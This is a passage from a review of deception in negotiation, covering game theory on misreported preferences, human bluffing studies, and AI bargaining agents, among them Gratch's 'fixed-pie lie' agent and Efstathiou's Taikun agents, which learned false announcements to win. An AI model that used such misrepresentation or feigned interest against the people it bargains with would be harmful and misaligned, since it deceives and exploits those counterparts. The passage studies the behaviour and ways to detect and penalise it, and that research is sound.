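The last two columns correspond to two standard rules for a fair bargain, which Kıbrıs (2008) explains in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*. The egalitarian rule makes the worse-off side's gain as large as possible. The Nash rule maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. Both rules measure gains from the no-deal payoff, which is zero here.

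Suppose first that the pair follow the egalitarian rule and settle ties by choosing the larger total. If both are honest, two divisions give the worse-off side 6 points. By the tie-break, they choose the one in which A gets four hats, so A scores 8 and B scores 6.

Now suppose A claims to have the same values as B, 5 points for the book and 1 for each hat. Two divisions now seem perfectly fair, at 5 points each. A could take all five hats and leave B the book, or take the book and leave B the hats. The totals are also equal, so the tie-break can't decide between them. But A would really get 10 points from the first division and nothing from the second.

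The false claim therefore lets A offer to give up the book in return for all the hats. If B accepts, B gets 5 points instead of 6 and believes that A got 5 as well. But B may instead hand over the book and keep the hats, since the book and the five hats are worth the same to B. If A gets the hats with probability *p*, the false claim earns A 10*p* points on average, while honesty earns a certain 8. The false claim is better for A only if *p* is above 0.8. If the two divisions were equally likely, A would average 5 points.

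A could refuse the book when B offers it, because neither side has committed to anything yet. But A would then have to explain why it no longer wants an item it had just claimed was worth half the pool.

The size of the lie matters too. If A claims that the book is worth all 10 points and the hats nothing, the egalitarian rule gives A the book and B the hats, so A scores zero. If A claims that the book is worth 4 points and each hat 1.2, the rule gives A all five hats with no tie, so A scores 10 without taking any risk. This smaller lie would be impossible in the Facebook game, where values are whole numbers and the pool is worth exactly 10 points to each player. With five hats and one book, the book could be worth only 0, 5 or 10.

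If the pair follow the Nash rule instead, A has nothing to gain by lying about its values. A already gets all five hats by being honest, because 10 times 5 is more than 8 times 6. If A claimed B's values, the two extreme divisions would again look equally good, since each would appear to have a product of 25. A would then get 10 points if it received the hats, the same as by being honest, and zero if it received the book.

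The same false claim can therefore raise A's score by 2 points, leave it unchanged or reduce it to zero. An agent trained by reinforcement learning will gain points from it only if its practice partners have ideas of fairness that the claim can exploit and rarely call the bluff.

### Misreported preferences in game theory

Economists have studied this kind of problem with models in which two bargainers report their preferences, truthfully or not, and a fixed rule then picks the deal. They usually look for an equilibrium, a pair of reports where neither bargainer could do better by changing only its own.

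In an early result from 1979, Crawford and Varian considered two people dividing a single good according to the Nash rule. Everyone knows that both want as much of the good as possible, so the bargainers can lie only about their attitudes to risk. The Nash rule gives less to a bargainer who is more averse to risk, and Crawford and Varian showed that each should claim to be as tolerant of risk as the rules allow, whatever the other does. The bargainers then get half each.

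Kıbrıs illustrates the incentive with a country negotiating to join the European Union. The two sides bargain over a tariff *t* between 0 and 1, which the country wants high and the EU wants low. Suppose the country is averse to risk and values the tariff at √*t*, while the EU values it at 1 − *t*. The Nash rule maximizes √*t* × (1 − *t*), which gives a tariff of one third. If the country claims to be indifferent to risk and reports its value as *t*, the rule maximizes *t* × (1 − *t*) and the tariff rises to one half.

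The result depends on which reports the rules allow. Crawford and Varian let bargainers claim to be averse or indifferent to risk, but not to enjoy it. In *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (2003), Gómez removed this restriction and found many equilibria instead of one. In his example, honest reports would give the more cautious bargainer a third of the goods. When bargainers can misreport, that bargainer gets half with the restriction and anywhere from a quarter to a half without it. Removing the restriction also gives an advantage to a bargainer who can commit to a report first.

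This theory explains lying about preferences but not feigned interest, because it involves only one good, which both sides want. It also applies little to an agent that learns to maximize its average points, because such an agent is already indifferent to risk and has no aversion to risk to hide.

Sobel's *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (1981) came closer to feigned interest by allowing several goods, so that bargainers can misreport how much they like one good compared with another. Sobel assumed that reported preferences must favour more goods over fewer and must not be risk-seeking. His result covers a class of bargaining rules that includes the Nash rule. He compared the outcomes with those of an imaginary market in which both bargainers have the same budget and each buys the best bundle it can afford. Whenever market prices make their purchases add up to the goods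 available, the resulting division is also an equilibrium outcome of the reporting game.

Suppose the book costs as much as five hats, and each bargainer has enough money for five hats. A buys the hats, and B, who likes the book and the five hats equally, can buy the book. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) explains that each bargainer can support such an outcome by reporting values in proportion to the market prices. B does this by telling the truth, and A does it by claiming B's values, which is the same lie as in the worked example.

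The lie was risky there because two divisions tied. Sobel made the choice between tied divisions part of each bargainer's strategy, so in equilibrium they can both choose the one in which A gets the hats. Negotiators who are only talking have no guarantee that they will both choose it, so Sobel's equilibrium shows only that the lie can be stable once both sides expect that division.

Kıbrıs also points out that the best report now depends on what the other side does. An agent that practices with one fixed partner is solving an easier problem than Sobel's, because it only has to find a good response to that partner, whose own behavior may be far from any equilibrium. A tactic learned this way could fail as soon as the partner changes.

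Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, asked more broadly whether any set of bargaining rules could make a buyer and a seller trade an object exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does. In their model, each side knows only its own value, and the two values are independent. Either side can refuse to take part, and no outsider subsidizes the trade. Each value can fall anywhere in a continuous range, and the two ranges overlap, so neither side knows in advance whether a trade would be worthwhile.

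Under these conditions, no set of rules has an equilibrium in which the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does. The proof uses the revelation principle. Any equilibrium of any bargaining game can be reproduced by a mediator who asks both sides for their true values and then makes the moves they would have made themselves. Neither side would gain by lying to the mediator, who already misstates its value in the game wherever that is profitable. It is therefore enough to prove that no procedure in which both sides do best by reporting honestly is fully efficient.

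One game that Myerson and Satterthwaite discuss shows how the loss arises. The buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each names a price, and if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. In an equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found, a seller with value *s* asks for 2*s*/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with value *b* offers 2*b*/3 + 1/12. A seller who values the object at 0.30 therefore asks for 0.45, while a buyer who values it at 0.50 offers about 0.42. They don't trade, although a trade would have created 0.20 of value. Under these strategies, they trade only if the buyer's value is at least 0.25 higher than the seller's. No other set of rules does better in this setting, and the traders still capture about 84% of the possible gains.

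Honesty is sometimes compatible with efficient bargaining, as an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite shows. Suppose the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, with equal chances. If they trade at a price of 2 whenever both agree, neither side gains by lying and every worthwhile trade takes place. The theorem doesn't apply here because the values can't fall anywhere in between.

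It doesn't apply directly to the Facebook game either, which has whole-number values, several items and no money. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, extended the analysis to two different assets, still with money. Efficient trade is possible when one side owns both assets and they are substitutes, meaning they are worth less together than separately, or when each side owns one asset and they are worth more together. It is impossible when each side owns one of two substitutes, or when one side owns both assets and they are worth more together. In the Facebook game, nobody owns the items at the start and their values add up, so this result doesn't show whether efficient trade is possible there.

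All three results describe ideal bargainers, and real ones often behave differently. In *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* (Parco and Murphy, 2012), people persistently misstated their values even when a bonus for reaching a deal was large enough to make honesty the best strategy whatever the other side did. Language models can also depart from the theory. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that when only one of two untrained models knew both price limits, the less informed model usually got the larger share of the gains, the reverse of what theory predicts.

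### When partners stop believing demands

False demands work because honest demands are informative, so they become less effective as more negotiators use them. Let *p* be the share of negotiators who truly want an item, and assume that all of them ask for it. Let *f* be the share of the others who ask for it anyway. The probability that someone who asks for the item really wants it is then

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

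Suppose half of all negotiators want the book. If nobody bluffs, everyone who asks for it wants it. If half of those who don't want it ask anyway, the probability that someone asking for it wants it falls to two thirds. If all of them ask, the probability is one half, the same as a partner's guess before hearing the request. Conceding the book then no longer looks like much of a sacrifice, and those who really want it can't convince anyone by asking.

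In the worked example, a suspicious B can also test A's claim with little risk by offering the book in exchange for all five hats. If A's values were as claimed, A would have no reason to object, since both bundles would be worth 5 points to A. If A refuses, B has good reason to doubt the claim and can hold out for the honest division, which is worth 6 points to B. If A accepts, B gets 5 points, the same as if B had believed A.

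This test works because a demand can leave the person making it worse off. Game theorists distinguish such moves from cheap talk, meaning messages that carry no penalty, commit the sender to nothing and can't be checked. Cao and colleagues compared the two by letting agents see each other's binding proposals, non-binding strings of arbitrary symbols, or both.

When both agents were rewarded only for their own points, they mostly repeated the same symbol. With symbols alone, they achieved 75% of the highest possible joint score, about the same as the 77% achieved with no communication. With both symbols and proposals, they achieved 87%. Agents rewarded for the sum of both scores learned to use the symbols and reached 99%. Cao and colleagues suspect that selfish agents failed partly because they had no memory of earlier games, so they couldn't punish a partner whose messages were false. *Emergent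 Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey of the field, mentions similar failures among selfish agents in other games.

These agents started without a language, so they had no established meanings to exploit. The 2017 agents, by contrast, started with a language in which "I need the hats" usually reflected a real preference, and they practiced with a partner that could not learn to distrust such claims. If the partner had kept learning, false demands would probably have earned fewer points over time.

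Agents that model each other's reasoning can go through this process too. In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023) simulated a buyer whose choices reveal its preferences to a seller. The buyer's only objective was its own reward, but it could reason about what the seller would infer, and it learned to make its choices less informative. Suspicious sellers learned to reinterpret those choices or ignore them. This deception depended on a model of the other side's beliefs, whereas in the credit assignment account an agent needs only a record of which actions led to reward.

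Suspicion can also do harm when the other side is telling the truth. In the simulations of *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, overly cautious agents mistook a sincere partner for a schemer and lost out. *Four Bridges* (2026) reports a similar result for recent language models playing a game in which one agent knew which room was deadly. In the 79 runs where that agent honestly warned the others, 44% of the agents who voiced skepticism entered the deadly room, compared with 21% of those who didn't. The skepticism may not have caused the whole difference, since the researchers didn't assign it at random. In a negotiation, a deal could similarly fall through because one side truthfully says it needs the book and the other has heard that claim too often to believe it.

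## Studies of people who feign interest

The 2017 agents learned to bargain by imitating people, so it matters whether people feign interest and what they gain from it. By 2017, negotiation researchers had studied both questions for two decades.

### Pretending to disagree

Early work focused on common-value issues, where both sides want the same outcome. Suppose a company wants a new recruit to work in Beijing, and she wants to go there too. If she realizes this before the company does, she can feign interest in a London job that is worth little to her, argue for it over Beijing for a while, and then "agree" to Beijing in return for a larger signing bonus.

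The recruit gains more from her concession than the 2017 agent did from giving up the books. The agent lost nothing, while the recruit gets the posting she wanted and a bonus. However, the company might believe her and offer her London instead.

The Facebook game has no issue quite like this, because a player who values an item always wants more of it. The nearest equivalent is an item that only one player values, since the other player loses nothing by giving it up.

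O'Connor and Carnevale (1997), in *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy*, studied feigned interest in a laboratory negotiation that included a common-value issue. Participants misrepresented their interest in that issue in 28% of their negotiations. As Schweitzer points out in *Conflict Frames and the Use of Deception* (2005), studies of this period generally recorded only whether deception occurred in a negotiation. A single misleading remark therefore counted the same as a long bluff.

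O'Connor and Carnevale found two forms of the tactic. In misrepresentation by commission, negotiators misstated which outcome they wanted. In misrepresentation by omission, they hid that they wanted the outcome the other side had offered. For example, the company might propose Beijing first, and the recruit might keep quiet about how much she likes the idea while she asks for a bonus.

Negotiators who feigned interest did well, but the best predictor of their results was how much they aspired to get. How accurately they understood the other side's interests mattered less. People who aim high may feign interest more and also bargain harder in other ways, so we can't tell how much of their success came from feigning interest.

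The tactic was more common among negotiators with individualistic motives, who cared about their own results and not the other side's. The reward in the 2017 training was individualistic in the same sense. The tactic was less common when both sides realized they wanted the same thing.

Negotiators may often fail to realize that they want the same outcome on an issue. O'Connor (1997), in *Motives and Cognitions in Negotiation*, found that pairs of individualistic negotiators shared little information, and that first offers largely determined the outcome on such common-value issues. A false opening position on one of these issues could therefore go unchallenged.

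### Issues worth zero points

A later experiment was closer to the 2017 agent's situation. In *Maybe It's Right, Maybe It's Wrong*, Olekalns, Horan and Smith (2013) had 94 undergraduates negotiate an employment contract in pairs. Each pair had nine issues to settle, and each person could earn up to $10 depending on their points. Each negotiator had one issue that was worth no points, which was the number of professional development days for employers and contract renewal for employees.

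Two coders examined every mention of these issues in the transcripts. They found an average of 0.56 false claims of value per negotiation, as when an employer said that professional development was "pretty important to me". Trades were more common, at 0.81 per negotiation, as when an employer offered 15 development days if the employee would start in Beijing. The researchers classed the trades as deception by omission, reasoning that offering to trade an issue implies that you value it.

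Negotiators who made more of these trades earned more points, while false claims of value had no detectable effect. *Sweet Little Lies*, by Olekalns, Kulik and Chew, reports the same result from a similar experiment with 120 people, who made an average of 0.64 false claims and 0.95 trades per negotiation. In the first experiment, the extra points came from issues on which one side's gain was the other's loss, but in the second they came from issues on which both sides could gain by trading.

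It isn't clear that the deception earned these points. The coders counted any trade involving a worthless issue, whether or not the negotiator had first pretended to want it. People also chose for themselves whether to make such trades, and better negotiators may make more of them. The results are better evidence that a worthless issue is useful in trades than that lying about its value helps.

Researchers have not found a simple rule for when people feign interest. In *Loose with the truth*, Olekalns and Smith (2007) found that negotiators deceived more when they saw the other side as benevolent and trustworthy, which suggests they were taking advantage of trusting partners. But in *Sweet Little Lies*, negotiators in mixed-sex pairs deceived more when they distrusted a partner who took an accommodating approach.

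These experiments make it more plausible that the 2017 agents learned from human dialogues to feign interest. However, students negotiating a contract aloud for up to $10 may bluff more or less often than the Mechanical Turk workers did in short typed chats.

### An agent built to misrepresent

Gratch and colleagues turned the tactic into a procedure that a program could follow. They designed the lie themselves rather than having their agent learn it from a reward, so their work can show what a well-planned misrepresentation might achieve, but not whether training an agent to earn points would produce one.

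The agent tells the "fixed-pie lie", pretending to have exactly the same preferences as its partner. The lie is easy to believe because it fits the common bias it is named after. People often assume that the other side wants just what they want, so that one side can only gain at the other's expense.

In their analysis, each side ranks the issues, and the ranks serve as points. Suppose an agent and a person are dividing a pear, a banana and an apple.

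| Fruit | Points to the agent | Points to the person | Points the agent claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pear | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Banana | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Apple | 1 | 3 | 3 |

If both were honest and could cut the banana in half, the fair division would give the agent the pear, the person the apple, and each of them half the banana, for 4 points each. When the agent lies, it offers the apple and keeps the other two fruits. The person believes that each side has received 3 points, but the agent has received 5, so it has gained 1 point at the person's expense.

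Gratch and colleagues compared lying with honesty for all 14,400 combinations of rankings that two negotiators can have over five issues. When the negotiators could divide each issue as finely as they liked, the liar always earned more by lying unless their preferences really were identical. When each issue had to go entirely to one side, lying sometimes gained nothing but never left the liar worse off.

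In the earlier example of one book and five hats, a similar lie could leave the liar with a worthless book. This agent faces less of that risk because it gets to choose among the deals that look fair. A real partner could test the lie by proposing the reverse deal, as B could in the book-and-hats example, and Gratch and colleagues recommend this defense.

The agent also must find out what its partner wants. It asks the partner to compare two issues at a time, such as whether they prefer apples to oranges. It chooses questions that reduce its largest possible loss from guessing the partner's ranking wrong. People expect information in return, so after each answer the agent claims to have the same preference. It can stop asking at any point and make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

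An agent that asks about its partner's preferences before feigning interest can avoid a lie that would backfire. If it pretended to love apples and then learned that its partner also disliked them, it would have to accept the apples or admit that it had lied. The 2017 agent took this risk when it asked for the worthless books in its first message, before the person had revealed anything, so its demand looks less like a carefully planned misrepresentation.

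The evidence on points earned comes from simulations with a truthful partner that accepted only offers that looked fair. The two sides ranked five issues in opposite orders, which leaves a lot of room for profitable lying. Gratch and colleagues compared the fixed-pie liar with an honest, helpful agent and with one that gave away as little useful information as possible. Both of the less helpful agents earned more than the honest one when they asked only a few questions. The fixed-pie liar did best when it had learned the partner's full ranking. At intermediate numbers of questions, the honest agent sometimes earned the most.

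To see whether people would accept such an offer, the researchers showed 75 Mechanical Turk workers a scripted conversation about dividing a basket of fruit. Each worker imagined being one of the negotiators and received the same offer, but what the other side said about its preferences varied. The ratings below are out of 5.

| What the other side revealed | Accepted the offer | Fairness | Satisfaction | Trust |
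|---|---|---|---|---|
| False preferences, matching the worker's | 88% | 3.73 | 3.73 | 3.15 |
| True preferences | 58% | 2.81 | 3.12 | 3.04 |
| No preferences | 56% | 3.04 | 3.26 | 3.19 |

After the lie, people were more likely to accept the offer and thought it was fairer. The differences in satisfaction were not statistically significant, and trust barely differed.

Harvard's Program on Negotiation says red herrings work because conceding false issues makes a negotiator seem flexible and cooperative. The scripted liar conceded nothing and did not seem more trustworthy, so its advantage probably came from making the deal itself look fair. Feigned interest could have both effects at once.

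In the honest version, however, the other side revealed its true preferences and then made a plainly lopsided offer. An honest negotiator who offered a fair division might have done just as well as the liar. The experiment therefore shows that a lie can make a selfish offer more acceptable, but not that liars generally reach more agreements than honest negotiators.

The workers also had no chance to argue, ask questions or make a counteroffer, whereas many of the people who bargained with the 2017 agents walked away. *Curtailing Deception* (Schweitzer and Croson, 1999) found that direct questions were particularly effective at reducing lies of omission but might increase outright lies. Asking an agent what the books are worth to it could therefore expose a bluff, or it could prompt the agent to back up a misleading demand with a false statement.

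### Whether people want an agent to deceive for them

In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) asked people whether they would let an agent bargaining for them use each of 17 tactics, on a scale from 1 ("I would never authorize this") to 7 ("I would certainly authorize this"). A combined deception score covered misrepresentation, withholding information, and using negative emotions such as anger to manipulate the other side.

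In the first of three studies, 741 people imagined negotiating over something important, such as a car or a house, either by programming an agent to do it or by doing it themselves. Those programming an agent endorsed deception slightly more, averaging 4.17 compared with 3.86. A second study of 173 people found a difference in the same direction, 4.00 compared with 3.74, but it was not statistically significant.

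Earlier research had suggested instead that people make their agents fairer than they are themselves. Participants in that research specified how the agent should respond to every possible offer. Mell and colleagues suggest that working through all the offers may have made people think harder about fairness, while general tactics are easier to rationalize.

People with more negotiating experience were more willing to use deception when they imagined negotiating for themselves, but experience made less difference when they imagined programming an agent. In the second study, among people with similar amounts of experience, those who reported less pleasant past negotiations endorsed deception more.

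People's ratings of misrepresentation averaged between 3.5 and 3.8 in the three studies, slightly below the midpoint of the scale, while their ratings of withholding information and tough bargaining both averaged about 5. Tough bargaining included opening with a demand far greater than one really hopes to get, much like the 2017 agent's request for everything except the ball. Misrepresentation included intentionally misrepresenting one's goals and interests. Many people might therefore let an agent demand books they don't want but object if it claimed to need the books.

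The third study tested whether a single negotiation could change people's minds about negotiating tactics. Each of 190 participants chose which tactics their own agent could use, then spent up to ten minutes dividing 20 items with an agent that supposedly represented someone else. Tough agents began by demanding nearly everything and conceded gradually, while fair agents made balanced offers. Some agents of each kind were polite and others were rude. None of the agents lied, and all answered questions about their preferences truthfully. Afterwards, participants rated the tactics again.

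Toughness paid in this setting. The tough agents averaged 36.6 points and the fair ones 32.0, while their human partners averaged 24.7 and 30.0.

*Welcome to the Real World*, by Mell, Lucas and Gratch, reported how facing a tough or fair agent affected the tactics people would authorize. Support for misrepresentation rose from 3.63 to 4.09 among people who had faced a tough agent, and went from 3.96 to 3.84 among those who had faced a fair one. On the combined deception score, the tough-agent group rose from 4.10 to 4.32 and the fair-agent group fell from 4.30 to 3.99. The two groups' changes differed significantly, but on the combined score only the fall was significant by itself. Whether the agent was polite or rude made no reliable difference.

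People gave these ratings minutes after a single negotiation, so the effect may not last. If it does, even an agent that has learned only to make greedy demands could make the people who bargain with it more willing to let their own agents lie.

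## Experiments that separate the bargaining move from its wording

The 2017 agent wrote its messages word by word, so training it to score points changed both its bargaining and its English. Other researchers have built agents that first choose a dialogue act, the bargaining move behind a message, and leave the wording to a separate component or a fixed phrase. When an agent chooses from a short list of moves, researchers can count how often it picks a misleading one and test what happens when they remove that move.

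### A trading game with a false statement on the menu

*Learning non-cooperative behaviour for dialogue agents* (Efstathiou and Lemon, 2014) described an agent that learned to make false statements about what it needed because they helped it win, three years before the Facebook paper.

The agent played Taikun, a two-player trading game with three resources: wheat, rock and sheep. Each player starts with one of each. Every round, the game either takes a resource away from a player or adds two, and the players can then offer to swap one resource for another. The first player to collect its target resources wins. The agent needed four wheat and five rocks, while its adversary needed wheat and sheep, so the agent had no use for sheep and the adversary had none for rocks.

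On its turn, the agent could propose one of six swaps or do nothing. In a second experiment, it could also announce "I really need wheat", "I really need rock" or, falsely, "I really need sheep".

Efstathiou and Lemon wrote the rules for two adversaries by hand. The strict adversary trades sensibly and ignores announcements. The gullible adversary plays the same way until it hears an announcement, then tries to hinder the agent by becoming less willing to hand over the resource the agent named and more willing to hand over the other two.

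"I really need sheep" is feigned interest that benefits the agent because the adversary guards its sheep and becomes more willing to part with wheat and rocks. Unlike the demand for books in the 2017 transcript, it works without the agent having to give up the sheep later as a concession.

The agent earned 1,000 points for a win or a draw and lost 100 for a defeat, with no reward for announcements. Efstathiou and Lemon trained it for 5.5 million games and tested it in 20,000 more. Without announcements, it won 49.2% of games against the strict adversary, which won 45.6%. With announcements, it won 55.6% against the gullible adversary, which won 41.4%. The gullible adversary plays like the strict one when the agent makes no announcements, so the announcements account for the extra wins. The agent often said that it needed wheat, which was true, and sheep, which was false.

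This is clearer evidence than the 2017 transcript that a reward for winning can teach an agent to make false statements, because we can compare the same kind of agent with and without them. But Efstathiou and Lemon supplied the false statement and built an adversary that the statement would mislead, so the agent only had to learn that using it helped it win. Lewis and colleagues did not give their agent a list of misleading moves, which makes their result more surprising but harder to interpret.

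### Misleading an adversary with true statements

Efstathiou (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning for Trading Dialogue Agents in Non-Cooperative Negotiations*, repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm. The agent now won 59.2% of games against the gullible adversary, but it almost never lied. In about 530,000 moves across the test games, it claimed to need sheep only 18 times. It said it needed wheat or rock about 156,000 times, and it did need both.

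These true announcements helped because an adversary that heard "I really need rock" held on to rocks it had no use for and became more willing to give up the wheat and sheep it needed to win. Efstathiou describes this as hiding information. A comparable statement might count as misleading but technically true on the honesty score that Miceli-Barone and colleagues use for price limits.

In an earlier version of the experiment, Efstathiou found that the agent could learn either approach from the same reward. After one training run it relied mainly on the true announcement about rock, and after another it relied more on the false one about sheep. The adversary in this version did not reset its trading habits between games, so the effect of the announcements could build up. The agent won 88.7% of the test games in the first run. It gained nothing from announcements against a third adversary,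 which combined gullible and strict rules.

Efstathiou defends the gullible adversary's reaction as sensible by testing adversaries that always withheld one resource and otherwise traded at random. The adversary that withheld wheat won 47.9% of its games and the one that withheld rock won 44.5%, both close to the strict adversary's 45.6%. A player who hears "I really need rock" may therefore have a reason to withhold rock. The adversary that withheld sheep won only 35.1%, so the reaction to the false announcement is harder to justify.

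An agent can mislead its opponent through ordinary trade offers, without a separate announcement. In *Learning non-cooperative dialogue policies to beat opponent models*, Efstathiou and Lemon (2015) moved to the trading part of the board game Catan, where the adversary inferred what the agent wanted from its offers. Their agents learned to influence those inferences, either legitimately or deceitfully, and achieved success rates up to 11% higher than those of a hand-written trading strategy. This is closer to the 2017 transcript, in which the agent asked for the books without making any explicit claim about them.

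### Penalties for getting caught

Efstathiou also gave the gullible adversary a chance to catch the agent. In one version, the chance of exposure was 1 in 10 at the agent's first announcement and rose with each further announcement, reaching certainty at the tenth. In another, it started at 1 in 20 and reached certainty at the twentieth. After catching the agent, the adversary either refused to trade for the rest of the game or won immediately.

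| Announcements allowed? | If the adversary catches the agent | Starting risk | Agent's wins | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | 49.5% | 45.6% |
| Yes | No penalty | – | 59.2% | 39.8% |
| Yes | Adversary stops trading | 5% | 51.8% | 45.6% |
| Yes | Adversary stops trading | 10% | 50.9% | 46.3% |
| Yes | Adversary wins the game | 10% | 49.7% | 46.2% |

When exposure meant losing the game, the agent learned not to make announcements. It made none in 20,000 test games and performed about as well as the agent that never had the option. When exposure only ended trading, the agent kept making announcements, about four per game with the 10% starting risk. This penalty was fairly mild, because players in Taikun keep receiving resources and so can still win without trading.

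The remaining benefit was small. According to the abstract of *Learning to manage risks in non-cooperative dialogues* (2014), an agent facing a 10% risk of exposure can win "an additional 4.5% of games" against a strong adversary. That matches the agent's 4.5-point lead in Efstathiou's thesis, 50.9% to 46.3%. However, the agent without announcements already led the strict adversary by 3.9 points, and adding announcements raised the agent's own win rate by only 1.4 points. The agents facing a ban on trading also had only 150,000 games of practice, compared with 1.5 million for the others, so they might have done better with more.

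An agent may benefit without misleading often. Efstathiou trained one agent that could try only one announcement per game while exploring new moves. It beat the gullible adversary by 9.9 points, compared with 10.3 for an agent without this limit. The limited agent learned to make its announcements mainly at the beginning of a game, when they had the most time to affect the adversary's trades.

In another test, the adversary looked for contradictions instead of counting announcements. If the agent said it needed wheat and then gave wheat away, the adversary caught it. Efstathiou tried this on an agent that had trained without risk of exposure. When getting caught meant losing the game, this agent won fewer games than the one that had learned to avoid announcements.

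A similar check could catch feigned interest in a negotiation over books and hats, because the tactic requires a negotiator to give up something it seemed to want. But honest negotiators do this too. Someone who says "I need the books" may really value them and still give them up to get a deal, so a partner that punishes every reversal would also punish real compromise.

### Ten people against the trained agents

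Efstathiou then had ten people each play three games against the agent with announcements and three against the agent without them. Counting draws as wins, the agent with announcements won 15 of its 30 games and the other won 16. The players also rated the two agents equally difficult to beat.

The announcements therefore brought no visible advantage against people, but 30 games per agent is too few to rule out an advantage as large as the one found against the gullible adversary. Taikun also depends heavily on luck, and many players discovered they could win about half their games by refusing to trade.

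Seven of the ten players thought the agent with announcements sometimes lied, two thought it always did, and one thought it never did. Seven described it as confusing, and nobody worked out which resources the agents needed. The agent may have hidden its goals without gaining anything, because it can't talk a player who has stopped trading into a bad trade.

Ten people also played Taikun against each other with real cards. Efstathiou reports that they often lied when proposing trades, which adds a little to the evidence that people use such tactics without encouragement.

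### From a message to a move and back

*Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that, unlike Taikun, allows free conversation. It divides the work of replying among three components. In one example, a ten-year-old television is listed for $275, and the buyer says that this is a little high and asks, "How about 150?"

The parser uses simple rules, such as treating the first mention of a price as a proposal, to turn the buyer's message into a dialogue act. Here it records "propose, 150" and leaves out the buyer's complaint about the television's age.

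The manager, a neural network trained on the sequences of acts in human negotiations, then chooses the next act, such as "counter, 245". Its only inputs are the acts so far and the details of the scenario, and it chooses from fewer than ten types of act.

Finally, the generator searches human-written sentences for the same type of act, picks one from a similar conversation, and fills in the new price. For example, the stored sentence "How about [price]?" becomes "How about $245?"

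In the game with books, hats and balls, the parser records how many of each item each agent would get. If an agent asks for the hat and two books, the act contains those items and quantities. The act has no label such as "bluff", but a researcher can compare the request with the agent's value function to see whether it asked for anything worth nothing to it.

He and colleagues first trained agents to imitate people, either word by word or act by act. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding points and penalizing failure to agree. As in the 2017 work, the agents practiced against a fixed imitation model. In the act-based agent, reinforcement learning changed which acts the manager chose but not how the generator worded them.

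The agents then bargained with Mechanical Turk workers, who also rated how much their partner had behaved like a reasonable human, on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the results for dividing books, hats and balls.

| Agent | Its score | Person's score | Deals agreed | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 5.5 | 5.3 | 78% | 4.6 |
| Imitation, by word | 4.7 | 5.0 | 70% | 3.8 |
| Imitation, by act | 5.2 | 5.0 | 67% | 3.2 |
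| Imitation, by act, with hand-written rules | 5.2 | 5.2 | 72% | 4.2 |
| Rewarded for points, by word | 2.9 | 1.8 | 33% | 1.7 |
| Rewarded for points, by act | 3.3 | 2.3 | 38% | 2.8 |

Among the agents rewarded for points, the act-based one was slightly more successful and seemed more human than the word-based one, which tended to choose an offer and repeat a sentence such as "i need the ball". Both did much worse than the imitation models they had started from, because most of their conversations ended without a deal.

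The act-based agent had learned to insist on its offer. He et al. attribute this to the practice partner, which gave in too easily, as also happened in 2017. Separating moves from words improved the agent's language but did not solve this problem.

The word-based agent in this comparison is weaker than the original Facebook agents. He and colleagues used Facebook's code but left out the regular updates on human dialogues and the rollouts to make the comparison between words and acts fair. Facebook's agent with reinforcement learning alone reached a deal with people in 67.3% of conversations. The low agreement rates in the newer experiment may therefore be partly due to the missing updates as well as the reward.

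He and colleagues don't report any feigned interest. An agent that never concedes can't complete the tactic anyway, because the tactic requires giving up the item it pretended to want. The agent might still demand items that are worthless to it, but they don't report how often it did. They published all the evaluation conversations, so other researchers could count these demands.

### A hand-written rule for conceding

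The agent with hand-written rules did make concessions. It estimated how much each item was worth to its partner, and when they disagreed, it gave up the item with the lowest value of

its own points for the item − its estimate of the partner's points for the item

The agent then asked for an item it estimated to be worthless to the partner. It scored 5.2 points and was the most human-like of the agents.

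We can apply the concession rule to the famous 2017 conversation, assuming that the agent has guessed the person's values correctly.

| Item | Points to the agent, each | Points to the person, each | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Book | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Hat | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The rule would give up the ball first, then the books, and the hats only as a last resort. The 2017 agent conceded in the same order.

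Like the simpler rule of dropping whatever is worth least, this rule can therefore make a greedy opening look like feigned interest. It is still a reasonable way to find an efficient deal, since it gives each item to whoever values it more. Any deception would lie in the opening demand, which the rule does not determine. When a hand-written rule controls the concessions, we can distinguish them from the opening demand, whereas the 2017 transcript shows only the combined result.

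### Learning the moves from their effects

He and colleagues had to decide in advance which types of move to recognize, whereas Yarats and Lewis had a network learn its own set from the human dialogues about books, hats and balls.

The network assigned each message one of 50 codes, then had to predict the next message and the likely deal from the codes alone. A code therefore had to capture how a message affected the rest of the negotiation. In one example, the pool contained two books, one hat and two balls. In one message the speaker asked for "the hat and 1 book", and in another the speaker refused to give up the hat but offered a book and two balls. Both messages propose the same division, and the network gave them the same code.

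Yarats and Lewis then trained one component to choose a code and another to turn the code into a message. Only the first component could see what the items were worth to the agent. If the agent asked for books more often when they were worthless to it than when it valued them, the difference had to come from the choice of code.

During reinforcement learning, the researchers trained only the agent's choice of bargaining move and kept the rest of the network fixed. This prevented the agent from earning points by drifting into strange language. When they trained the whole network, the agent could also achieve high rewards, but its language became less human-like.

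The next table compares the agents in conversations with people, who rated their partner's language from 1 to 5. People bargaining with each other scored 6.64 and rated their partner's language 3.85.

| Method | Score, by word | Score, by code | Language, by word | Language, by code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.30 | 5.42 | 3.56 | 3.68 |
| With reinforcement learning | 6.01 | 6.26 | 3.52 | 3.60 |
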